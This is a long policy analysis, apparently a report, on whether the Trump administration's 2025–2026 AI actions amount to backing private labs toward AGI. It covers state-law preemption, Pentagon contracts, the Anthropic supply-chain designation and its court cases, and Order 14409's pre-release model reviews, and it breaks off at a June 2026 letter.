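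Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on December 3, 2026, after the House passed it by 249 votes to 176. The law sets faster timetables for permits, narrows environmental reviews, limits lawsuits and makes it harder for a president to cancel existing permits. It also requires new AI data centers to cover the electricity costs they add, according to the Associated Press' *Trump signs permitting reform bill targeting energy costs and project delays* (2026).

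People disagreed about whether this was a data center bill. According to Heatmap, opponents planned to attack it as one within hours of its release, while some supporters insisted that it would not help data centers at all. Heatmap rejected both claims. Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, noted that the text is mostly about other things, but thought it was "very much a data center bill" because electricity is the main obstacle to new AI infrastructure. That is a fair description of the law's effect but weaker evidence of its purpose, because Congress had been trying to pass some version of permitting reform for decades, and the law also speeds up solar farms, pipelines and public transit. Trump presented it as a way to compete with China, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Trump signs energy permits bill* (2026), and the White House's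 *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026) opens with faster permits, lower costs and jobs.

The labs' interests conflicted with other people's over the rule on electricity costs, and the labs lost, but they didn't lose much. The Paducah project will cost about $56 billion per gigawatt, including power plants. At that price, the 10-gigawatt campus in Ohio would cost around $550 billion. SB Energy's $4.2 billion for transmission would be less than 1% of that, and adding the $33.3 billion for gas plants would bring the share to about 7%. Officials could protect households at that level of spending without slowing the labs much. A harder test would be a region short of power, where the government had to choose between delaying a lab's data center and letting everyone's bills rise.

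## Removing federal rules and challenging state AI laws

On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, Biden's main policy on AI safety. Biden had used the Defense Production Act to make companies report to the Commerce Department when they trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. (A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion operations a second, would reach that total in about 29 days.) The companies had to report on their training runs, how they protected the model weights, and the results of safety tests, but they did not need permission to train or release a model. In September 2024 the department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when Trump took office.

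Three days later Trump signed Order 14179, which called for the Action Plan. He also had his advisers review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and told the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of AI dominance (Federal Register, 2025). His stated reasons for wanting dominance were human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security.

The repeal counts as federal backing, but it can hardly have brought AGI much closer, because the reports took some staff time and did not delay training. From the reports, the government would have learned which companies were attempting the largest training runs and how well they guarded the results. A government relying on private labs for AGI would normally want that information. Officials may have thought they could get it by asking, and in June 2026 they began seeking access to new models before release.

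### What Order 14365 does

State legislatures, meanwhile, enacted 145 AI laws in 2025, over 50% more than the year before, according to S&P Global. Republicans in Congress tried to block such laws with a ten-year moratorium, but the Senate rejected it 99 to 1, as the consulting firm ML Strategies (2026) noted.

Trump then tried to override state AI laws without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he describes a race with adversaries for "supremacy" in AI and objects to 50 different sets of state rules, which he says are particularly hard on startups. But a president cannot repeal a state law. Preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, must rest on an act of Congress or on powers that Congress has given an agency. *Trump Executive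 Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025), a summary by the law firm ZwillGen, points out that the state laws remain enforceable unless Congress or a court acts. The order therefore relies on lawsuits, federal money and agency proceedings.

The Justice Department has a new AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. It can argue that a law interferes with interstate commerce, conflicts with existing federal regulations, or is otherwise unlawful.

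The Commerce Department had until March 11, 2026 to publish a list of "onerous" state laws to help identify which ones to challenge. The list had to include any law that requires AI models to alter their "truthful outputs". For example, if a state required the developer of a hiring tool to correct scores that rank women below men, the corrected scores would be less truthful under the administration's theory, so the state would be requiring a deception that federal consumer law forbids. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was supposed to explain when that theory applies.

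The list also had to include laws that unconstitutionally force developers to disclose information. This could affect frontier model laws, which mostly require disclosure. After the list was published, the Federal Communications Commission would consider a national disclosure standard to replace conflicting state ones.

States on the list would lose any federal broadband money left over after paying for the networks. Agencies also had to consider making other grants conditional on a state either passing no conflicting AI law or promising not to enforce one while it had the money.

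Agencies were slow to carry this out. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on April 24 that the Commerce list, the broadband conditions and the FTC's statement were all more than a month overdue. At the end of June, about $20 billion in broadband money was still on hold, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reported that the threat still influenced Virginia lawmakers to hold back on AI bills, although the Commerce Department had not yet identified any law as onerous.

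### Which state laws the administration attacked

Many state AI laws deal with ordinary uses, such as screening job applicants or running chatbots for children, but a few apply only to frontier developers. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to companies that train models using more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. The largest must publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. The law also covers reporting of serious safety incidents and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which became law that December, requires developers to disclose their risk assessments and plans for reducing the risks, according to PYMNTS.

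In court, the administration challenged state laws on ordinary uses of AI. An administration that wanted to remove legal obstacles to AGI would be expected to challenge the laws on frontier models first.

| State measure | Whom it binds | What the administration did |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's AI Act | Developers and users of AI in sensitive decisions | Named it in Order 14365 and joined a lawsuit against it |
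| Minnesota's "nudification" ban | Providers of AI that makes fake nude images | Supported a lawsuit against it |
| Utah's HB 286 (a bill) | Frontier developers | Pressed lawmakers to drop it |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Criticized it and asked Congress to override such laws |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Asked Congress to override such laws |

Colorado's law is the only state AI law that Order 14365 mentions. xAI sued to block it on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department moved to join the case two weeks later, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement the same day, and the court blocked enforcement completely three days later, according to Jung's *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*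 (2026). The legislature then replaced the law with a narrower one.

The Justice Department argued that Colorado's AI law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The law required AI companies to prevent unintentional disparities by race and sex, but exempted some discrimination meant to advance diversity. This argument is part of the administration's wider campaign against diversity programs and has little to do with how capable AI becomes. The law firm Proskauer quotes the department as saying that success in the AI race depends on "innovation and adoption across sectors". *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that a federal proposal in July still cited the Colorado law after the state had repealed it.

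In August the department also backed xAI's suit against Minnesota's ban on nudification tools, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). In both cases it helped a frontier lab, but the disputes were about how people use finished products. Neither case involves SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, although two Republican members of Congress, Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy, named the New York law as a target in a letter.

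Utah is the main exception. HB 286 covered only developers that had trained a model with at least 10^26 operations, according to PPC Land. It would have required them to publish safety and child-protection plans and protect whistleblowers. On February 12, 2026, the White House sent Utah's Senate majority leader a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which called the bill "unfixable". Officials had spoken several times with the sponsor, Republican representative Doug Fiefia, without offering any change that would satisfy them, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The bill had passed its committee unanimously, but it never received a final vote, according to the Utah public radio station UPR (2026).

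The law firm Mintz (2026) noted that the administration opposed HB 286 even though Order 14365 had hinted at an exemption for child safety. The bill's Senate sponsor told reporters that the White House had raised national security concerns, but he did not explain them when asked, according to KUER (2026).

In the fight over state laws, this episode is the best evidence for delegated pursuit. Officials overruled legislators from their own party to protect a handful of labs, apparently for security reasons they kept private. But they refused to suggest any amendment, so they seem to have objected to any state regulation of frontier AI, however light the burden. A frontier AI law from a Republican state would also have weakened the case for the single national standard they were about to propose to Congress.

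The burden would have been light. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, and by August 2026 Anthropic was taking in about $65 billion a year, or $1 million roughly every eight minutes. Officials could still have worried that disclosure laws would lead to stricter ones, such as a requirement for state approval before a training run.

### The March 2026 framework

In its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a short list of legislative requests, the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating "AI development", because development crosses state lines and affects foreign policy and national security. It also wanted to protect developers from state penalties when other people use their models to break the law, and it opposed any new federal body to regulate AI. Under this plan, Congress would have overridden SB 53 and the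 RAISE Act without having to replace them with anything similar. States could still have enforced their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children's safety.

This part of the framework does pass the selection test, because rules on development mostly burden the companies that build the most capable models. The administration also stated its aim in the framework, where it referred to a "national strategy to achieve global AI dominance".

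The framework would also let states keep their zoning power over data centers, and Order 14365 contains a similar exemption. This is an odd concession for a government trying to reach AGI quickly, because a zoning decision can stop a lab from building, while a disclosure law just adds some paperwork. In November 2026, voters approved more than 30 local and state measures restricting data centers. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in US data center capacity.

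Officials were already asking Congress to preempt state AI laws, an idea that had lost 99 to 1. They may have assumed that Congress would never override local zoning, but poor odds had not stopped them from seeking preemption. On the priority test, they put respect for local control, or fear of local opposition, ahead of compute.

### Preemption after the midterm elections

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a compromise that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years while requiring audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that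 a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The White House also tried to win votes by tying preemption to new rules on children's safety, according to Zweifel-Keegan's column for a privacy professionals' association.

Neither attempt had succeeded when Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, upending Republican plans for preemption (Rijo, 2026, *Democrats win Congress*). Bills that have not passed expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Hashim expects that Congress to pass a stronger law that requires the most powerful models to be tested and approved and limits the states more narrowly. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, urged Democrats not to wait for the 2028 election.

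Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that Trump could veto such a law. The early results that Hashim reported give Democrats as many as 56 senators and 261 representatives, so an override would need at least 11 Republican votes in the Senate and 29 in the House. But a veto would leave SB 53 and the RAISE Act in force, so Trump may have to choose between federal rules and state ones.

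In December 2026, Order 14365 remained in force, but Congress had not passed the national standard it calls for, and most state AI laws were still enforceable. The privacy group EPIC had contested every federal attempt to preempt these laws since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

### Who gains, and what the labs want

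Many kinds of businesses would gain from fewer state rules. The US Chamber of Commerce supported a moratorium, according to S&P Global (2025), and a technology trade group estimated that a ten-year pause would save the federal government $600 billion through cheaper purchases and higher tax revenue. The trade group had an interest in the outcome, but its estimate shows that lobbyists were promising growth from using AI. When the court blocked Colorado's law, employers who screened applicants with AI benefited, as did xAI. In EPIC's *White House AI Framework Protects AI Companies, Not People* (2026), the group's director complained that the March framework put corporate interests ahead of the public's, which could be true whether or not anyone in the White House cared about AGI.

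Striking down the frontier laws would mainly benefit the labs, but not all of them wanted it. OpenAI had asked for relief from state laws in March 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a political fund described by GZERO Media. xAI went to court. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and put money into a rival fund. Barrientos, in *AI Is Buying the 2026 Midterms*, reported that outside groups spent more than $15 million in one congressional primary for and against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a bill on disclosing AI safety incidents. The administration's policy therefore suited some of the labs but went against what Anthropic wanted.

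Sacks and Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued about this in August 2026, as Kahn (2026) describes in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* The argument began on a podcast that Sacks cohosts, when investor Gavin Baker said he had heard that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called the claim "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks repeated his charge that the company was using fear of AI to win rules that only it could easily follow.

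Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller competitors, for example by exempting firms below a certain revenue or training budget. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power, because powerful models need so much compute, but denied that only a few companies would survive. Sacks answered that a regulator would create long queues for model approval and handicap the country against China. He wrote that Amodei thought frontier AI was too powerful to distribute, while "we believe it is too powerful to centralize".

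Amodei has the better argument about small firms, since a rule that exempts them can hardly drive them out. Sacks's worry about queues is more serious, because a few months' delay matters a lot if rival models are only months apart. Kahn thought Sacks offered a false choice, and noted that restaurants compete fiercely despite safety rules and that China already regulates some parts of AI more strictly than the United States does.

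Sacks's position fits a market of competing firms much better than a single national AGI effort. It doesn't rule out delegated pursuit, since Operation Warp Speed also backed rival companies, but Sacks wanted competition to prevent any one company or agency from controlling the technology. He had said much the same in August 2025, when he was calling AGI overhyped. A year later he accepted that frontier AI would be very powerful, but still gave no sign of wanting the government to steer it toward a goal. But he had left his post as AI czar by then, so his "we" may not have included everyone still in the White House.

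### Whether leaving the labs alone is a way of backing them

Someone who thinks the US has a de facto AGI strategy can argue that leaving a company unregulated helps it as much as a subsidy would. A lab benefits from being free to train any model without testing or approval, and the government chose to allow this. The argument works if officials held back rules in order to reach AGI sooner, but it fails if they did the same for industries unrelated to AGI.

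The Trump administration's efforts to remove federal rules and challenge state laws extended well beyond AI. A week after signing Order 14179, Trump told agencies to identify ten existing regulations to repeal for every new one they proposed. In April 2025 he directed the attorney general to identify state climate laws that burdened energy companies and stop their enforcement, and the Justice Department sued four states within about a month. Eight months after the April directive, Order 14365 applied nearly the same method to state AI laws.

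The government also used grants this way elsewhere. Dayen (2026), in *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections*, reported that if California accepted a $1.42 billion broadband grant, it could not enforce its internet regulations for 14 years. The Progressive State Leaders Committee's *Cases* lists a lawsuit challenging federal officials for overriding a California law on propane cylinder waste, and another against a rule that exempts nearly all businesses from a law meant to help investigators find money laundering. Since the administration has relieved almost every business of that duty, it could relieve the labs of theirs for reasons unrelated to AGI.

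AI did get more attention than propane. The administration gave it its own litigation task force, and White House officials called a state legislator about a single bill. This shows AI was a priority, but most of the attention went to AI in general. Only the pressure on Utah and the proposed ban on state regulation of AI development were specifically about building more capable models. The case for an AGI strategy would be much stronger if the administration had left Colorado's hiring rules alone and sued California over SB 53.

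## Pentagon contracts with the labs and the dispute with Anthropic

Lawsuits against state AI laws gave the labs more freedom, but defense contracts can take some of it away because the buyer sets terms. In 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, one of the companies a federal AGI strategy would presumably rely on, over a disagreement about terms.

### What the Pentagon bought

In June 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed an agreement with OpenAI worth up to $200 million. On July 14 it announced agreements of the same size with Anthropic, Google and xAI, but not Meta.

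The four contracts have a combined ceiling of $800 million, which is the most the Pentagon may pay. The official notice of OpenAI's award, reproduced by the federal contracts database HigherGov, shows that the office committed $1,999,998 at signing, or 1% of that contract's ceiling. Breaking Defense (2025) noted that the full sum for all four labs depended on the office exercising its options. Later payments are hard to trace. Poulson, an independent journalist who wrote about a separate $3.5 million OpenAI contract with US Cyber Command, complained that public disclosure of such agreements was crumbling. Anthropic is very unlikely to have received its full $200 million, since the Pentagon broke with the company less than eight months into a two-year agreement.

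OpenAI's award is an "other transaction agreement", a type of contract that frees an agency from most of the usual purchasing rules. Agencies often use it for prototypes, and if the prototype works, they can order more without a new competition. The government pays OpenAI fixed sums rather than reimbursing its costs.

OpenAI's tasks under the award fit the description of adapting a commercial product to a new use, which can count as a prototype in military contracting. GovCon Wire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work* lists the analysis of purchasing data and support for cyber defense. OpenAI, quoted by The Washington Times, spoke of transforming the department's "administrative operations". HigherGov files the award under DA10, the government's product code for business software delivered as a service, while codes for research and development begin with a different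 letter. Some of the paperwork does look like research funding, since the notice calls for OpenAI to "develop prototype frontier AI capabilities" and the first $2 million came from the Pentagon's budget for research, development, testing and evaluation.

According to the July announcement, reprinted in Intelligence Community News' *CDAO partners with frontier AI companies*, all four awards were meant to speed up the Pentagon's "adoption" of advanced AI. The labs would build "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps with little supervision. When xAI announced its award, it also announced that any federal agency could now buy its existing products, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025).

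The contracts were also far too small to fund the development of AGI. If the Pentagon had spent the maximum on all four contracts over two years, it would have paid $400 million a year, about 0.3% of what OpenAI alone planned to spend each year on Stargate. The Pentagon was mostly paying to adapt existing models to its own work, and investors were paying to develop new ones.

The labs also got other benefits from the contracts, such as experience with hard military problems and a customer that impresses other customers. In return, OpenAI's new government program was supposed to give officials some insight into the company's plans. A principal monitoring its agent would want that information, but OpenAI offered it as part of a sales pitch.

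On the selection test, the awards favor AGI-seeking firms more clearly than any of the data center programs do. The Pentagon chose four companies because they lead the development of the most advanced models. But a customer who only wanted the best software available in 2025 would have chosen nearly the same companies, so the selection is weak evidence that the Pentagon was pursuing AGI.

### The 2026 strategy and NSPM-11

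In December 2025 the Pentagon (which Trump had renamed the Department of War that September) launched GenAI.mil, an internal platform that gives military and civilian staff access to commercial chatbots. Google's Gemini was the first available, and the department arranged to add models from xAI and OpenAI.

The fiscal 2026 defense act, passed the same month, requires the Pentagon's steering committee on advanced AI to study how the technology could develop toward AGI and how rivals are pursuing it.

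On January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Pentagon. In it, he asked for the newest commercial models to reach military users within 30 days of public release. Under a heading that included "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he also required every contract for AI services to permit "any lawful use".

Trump extended much of this approach to the intelligence agencies on June 5. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced Biden's memorandum of October 2024 and never mentions AGI. Adoption is the first of its four "pillars". Agencies must make the most advanced frontier models widely available to their staff "without delay". They had 120 days to change their purchasing rules so that they could quickly adopt new models from several vendors and close the gap between the models available to the public and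 those available to national security staff. Small Wars Journal (2026) called this a tacit admission that classification and purchasing bureaucracy had left the military behind commercial users.

A government in that position is a customer trying to keep up. If it were directing the pursuit of AGI, it would expect to get the newest systems before the public. Officials began seeking early access to models that same month, but NSPM-11 itself sets only the goal of catching up.

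Three other provisions could matter more to an AGI strategy:

- **Computing.** Officials had 90 days to plan enough computing power for the national security agencies, including high-security facilities for "next-generation AI systems operating at scale". Such facilities could train models as well as run them, though the memorandum mentions only access and use.
- **Security.** Agencies were to help willing companies protect their most advanced technology, for example by vetting personnel and by stopping distillation attacks, in which a rival trains a model on the outputs of a better one. This brings back, in voluntary form, some of the protection that Trump dropped with Biden's order on data centers.
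- **Research.** Agencies must give priority to research that makes AI reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum has no matching instruction for research on greater capability.

A government would want all three whether it had entrusted AGI to private labs or wanted dependable military software and a lead over China.

The memorandum is stricter about control, requiring agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or substantially change it without federal approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must also end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the new policy. Exceptions can last a year at most, and the agency head must report each one to the White House. Trump signed the memorandum three months after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic.

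### The assurances that Anthropic wanted

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The fullest account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which sets out the undisputed facts. The Pentagon's security agency gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a version for national security work whose terms eventually allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations.

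Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon always prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping it.

In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing Claude's place on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked the company to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he wrote that a promise to obey the law was not enough, because AI made things possible that existing law did not anticipate. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

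The Pentagon argued that elected and appointed officials, not suppliers, should decide how the country fights. This is a serious argument, because if every contractor could set its own ethical limits on the use of its weapons or software, commanders would have to remember whose rules applied to what. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who negotiated for the department, later said that Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. But the Pentagon had accepted both limits when it signed the 2025 agreement, and it could still buy elsewhere.

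### The Defense Production Act threat and the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supplies for national defense, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.

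The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argued in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026) that the act's ambiguities "cut both ways" and that the lawfulness of such an order would depend on what the government demanded. An order to supply the existing Claude on new terms would be closer to the act's ordinary use than an order to train a different model.

The U.S.-China Commission had wanted to use the same act to get chips to the labs sooner. Hegseth threatened to use it to change the military's terms of use for a finished product, which would not have brought AGI any closer.

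Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with the company.

Hegseth's ban, taken literally, would have applied to Amazon and Google, which sell cloud services to the Pentagon and provide much of Anthropic's computing power. Without them, Anthropic could hardly have trained its next model. The narrower formal designation that Hegseth signed on March 3 excluded Anthropic from supplying national security systems, directly or through another contractor.

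Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced its own agreement to put models on the Pentagon's classified network. Altman said the department shared OpenAI's principles against domestic mass surveillance and in favor of human responsibility for the use of force. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the agreed safeguards "safety theater". If Altman's description was accurate, the Pentagon objected less to the principles than to a supplier's power to enforce them.

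On March 2, Michael signed the four-page memo that justified the designation and described Anthropic as hostile. The talks still continued, and on March 4, the day the company received its designation letter, he wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about a new draft contract.

### Two courts and two answers

The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In late March, a judge in California blocked the government's actions while the case continued. On April 8, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation made under the other law. It weighed "financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military secures vital AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

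| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A military purchasing law aimed at sabotage by adversaries | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Final ruling | August 27, 2026, for Anthropic | September 25, 2026, for the Pentagon, 2-1 |
| Main reason | Officials had punished Anthropic for criticizing them | Weighing the risks of a new technology is the secretary's job |
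| What came next | Observers expected the government to appeal | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13 |

The California judge found that officials had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic, and the Fifth by giving it no chance to respond first. The government had claimed that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. It backed away from this claim in court, where the evidence showed that the company could not access a model once the Pentagon was running it. Government lawyers also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's remaining claim was that Anthropic could not be trusted. The judge concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of the company for its "arrogance".

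In Washington, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao held that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Katsas and Rao had suggested at a hearing in May that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the vendor might be enough to justify the label. Every frontier model is unpredictable, so by that standard almost any lab that fell out with the secretary could be labeled a supply chain risk.

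Anthropic similarly argued in its petition to the full court that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to take the case because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

The court's docket also includes briefs supporting Anthropic. Dean Ball, who drafted most of the Action Plan, joined a brief on the company's side, as did the Foundation for American Innovation. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed another in their personal capacities. Among former officials, Ball has the best-documented belief that the plan was partly about very advanced AI, and he opposed what the Pentagon did. The people who made that decision in February 2026 were probably not thinking about AGI.

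### What it means to punish a leading lab

A government determined to build AGI would hardly have treated Anthropic as the Pentagon did. Hegseth himself described Claude as exceptional, and the Pentagon could have switched suppliers quietly with Amodei's help. Officials instead ordered a boycott that could have deprived the company of its computing power. Anthropic told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. None of this gave the military a better model. If officials were pursuing AGI, they put the government's authority over its suppliers first when the two goals conflicted.

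But the loss may have looked small to the people who chose it. The country had at least four other frontier labs, and a government that expects one of several companies to succeed can hurt one of them and still rely on the rest. Hegseth may also have expected Anthropic to give in before the threat did any harm.

The dispute can also be read the opposite way, as a sign that the government regards the labs as its instruments. A government that sees them that way cannot let one of them decide which orders to follow, and punishing one in public warns the rest. The California judge's finding about a public example fits this reading well, as does NSPM-11, which turned the demand made of Anthropic into a rule for every supplier. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, a former frontier-lab engineer writing as jhallard described the dispute as the "opening volley" of a longer struggle over state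 control. In April, The Atlantic's *What Happens If America Nationalizes AI?* described officials exploring ways to gain more power over the labs, with nationalization as the most extreme option.

This second inference is sound as far as it goes, but it doesn't establish what the instrument is for. The Pentagon's recorded demands all concerned what soldiers and analysts could do with Claude as it was. Officials did not ask Anthropic to train larger models, share its research or report how close it was to AGI. They have also been hard on suppliers that have nothing to do with AGI. Bloomberg Government's *Creeping Control of Military Industry Unsettles Some Lawmakers* (2026) grouped the blacklisting with Trump's demands that defense contractors stop buying back their shares and limit their chief executives' pay, and with the federal stakes in Intel and the rare-earths miner MP Materials. The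 dispute is good evidence that the administration wants obedient military suppliers, but it adds little to the case that the administration wants AGI.

Anthropic announced Mythos, a much stronger model, on April 7, and the government's response slightly complicates the indifference reading. Ten days later, senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on the model, and the court order cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it. Officials had declared the company a danger in March but wanted its newest model in April, so they plainly cared who was at the frontier. But Mythos was immediately useful for finding software weaknesses, so they had reason to want it regardless of what Anthropic might build next.

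Several facts that are not public would help to separate a government pursuing AGI from one that wants obedient suppliers of useful tools.

| Question | Answer that points to pursuing AGI | Answer that points to wanting useful tools |
|---|---|---|
| What did officials discuss before they designated Anthropic? | Whether the other labs could reach AGI without it | Only military operations, trust and the contract |
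| Why did they narrow the ban on doing business with Anthropic? | To protect its training of new models | Because the law allowed no more, or large contractors objected |
| What do the classified contracts with other labs require? | Progress reports, capability targets or rights to unreleased models | Permission for all lawful uses, and reliable service |
| What will the computing facilities in NSPM-11 do? | Train new frontier models | Run existing models on secret data |

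The first question already has a partial answer. Michael's memo dealt with the risk that someone might manipulate Claude and with Anthropic's behavior in the negotiations and the press. The California judge also found nothing in the record about what milder measures the department had considered. Officials who failed to consider them probably did not study the effect on frontier research either, though they may have discussed it without writing it down.

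A dispute over a lab's refusal to build more capable models would be better evidence of whether the government is counting on the labs for AGI than any of these documents. Anthropic refused two uses of its models but kept building more capable ones. Suppose a lab instead accepted every lawful military use but announced that it would train nothing more powerful than its current model. A government that was counting on the labs for AGI would have to object immediately, while one that wanted useful tools would have little to complain about until a competitor's model was clearly better.

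## Model testing and the forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models, June 2026

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about how one customer could use finished models. In June 2026 other officials began to influence when labs could release new models, and to whom.

The change followed Mythos, which Anthropic had shared only with selected companies and agencies because of its hacking ability. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, Trump pulled an early version of an order on such models amid concerns that it could hurt American competitiveness. A critic in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, wrote that the final version differed mainly in cutting the review from 90 days to 30.

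### What Order 14409 asks of the labs

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2. In it, he credits America's lead in AI partly to the country's refusal to overregulate and says that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations". His stated aims are to protect computer systems from attack, stop adversaries from stealing American technology and develop American AI capabilities. The order does not mention AGI.

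Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of a model's hacking ability to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask for this decision while the model is still in development. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", outside organizations that get the model early. The government helps choose these partners. The public could wait longer than 30 days, because that period comes before release to the partners, though many news reports describe it as coming before public release.

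All of this is voluntary. The order also states that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models.

Officials chose a threshold that measures hacking ability, the danger they were worried about, so it would be a poor way to detect AGI. A model that could do most office work and scientific research but was mediocre at hacking would fall below it, while a specialized hacking model could exceed it. General ability and hacking skill have tended to rise together, though, so the tests probably catch the most general models anyway.

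### Who reviews the models

The Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency had 60 days to design the framework with White House offices and others. A small center in the Commerce Department seems to be responsible for much of the testing. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, named the center when a House committee asked who had assessed Anthropic's models, according to S&P Global.

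ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its findings. Officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. A government relying on private labs to deliver AGI would presumably want a stronger agency to inspect them, although the NSA's classified work may be much larger than the center's.

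The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies taking part. The best-documented reviews, of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, took place before the framework was finished. Officials kept using the process afterward. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes 28 messages, sent to labs between June 25 and September 17, that identified the partners cleared to receive a covered model early. The government has not released the names of the labs, models or partners.

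### The letter of June 12

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, which Newsday described as a limited version of the more advanced Mythos 5. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about both models.

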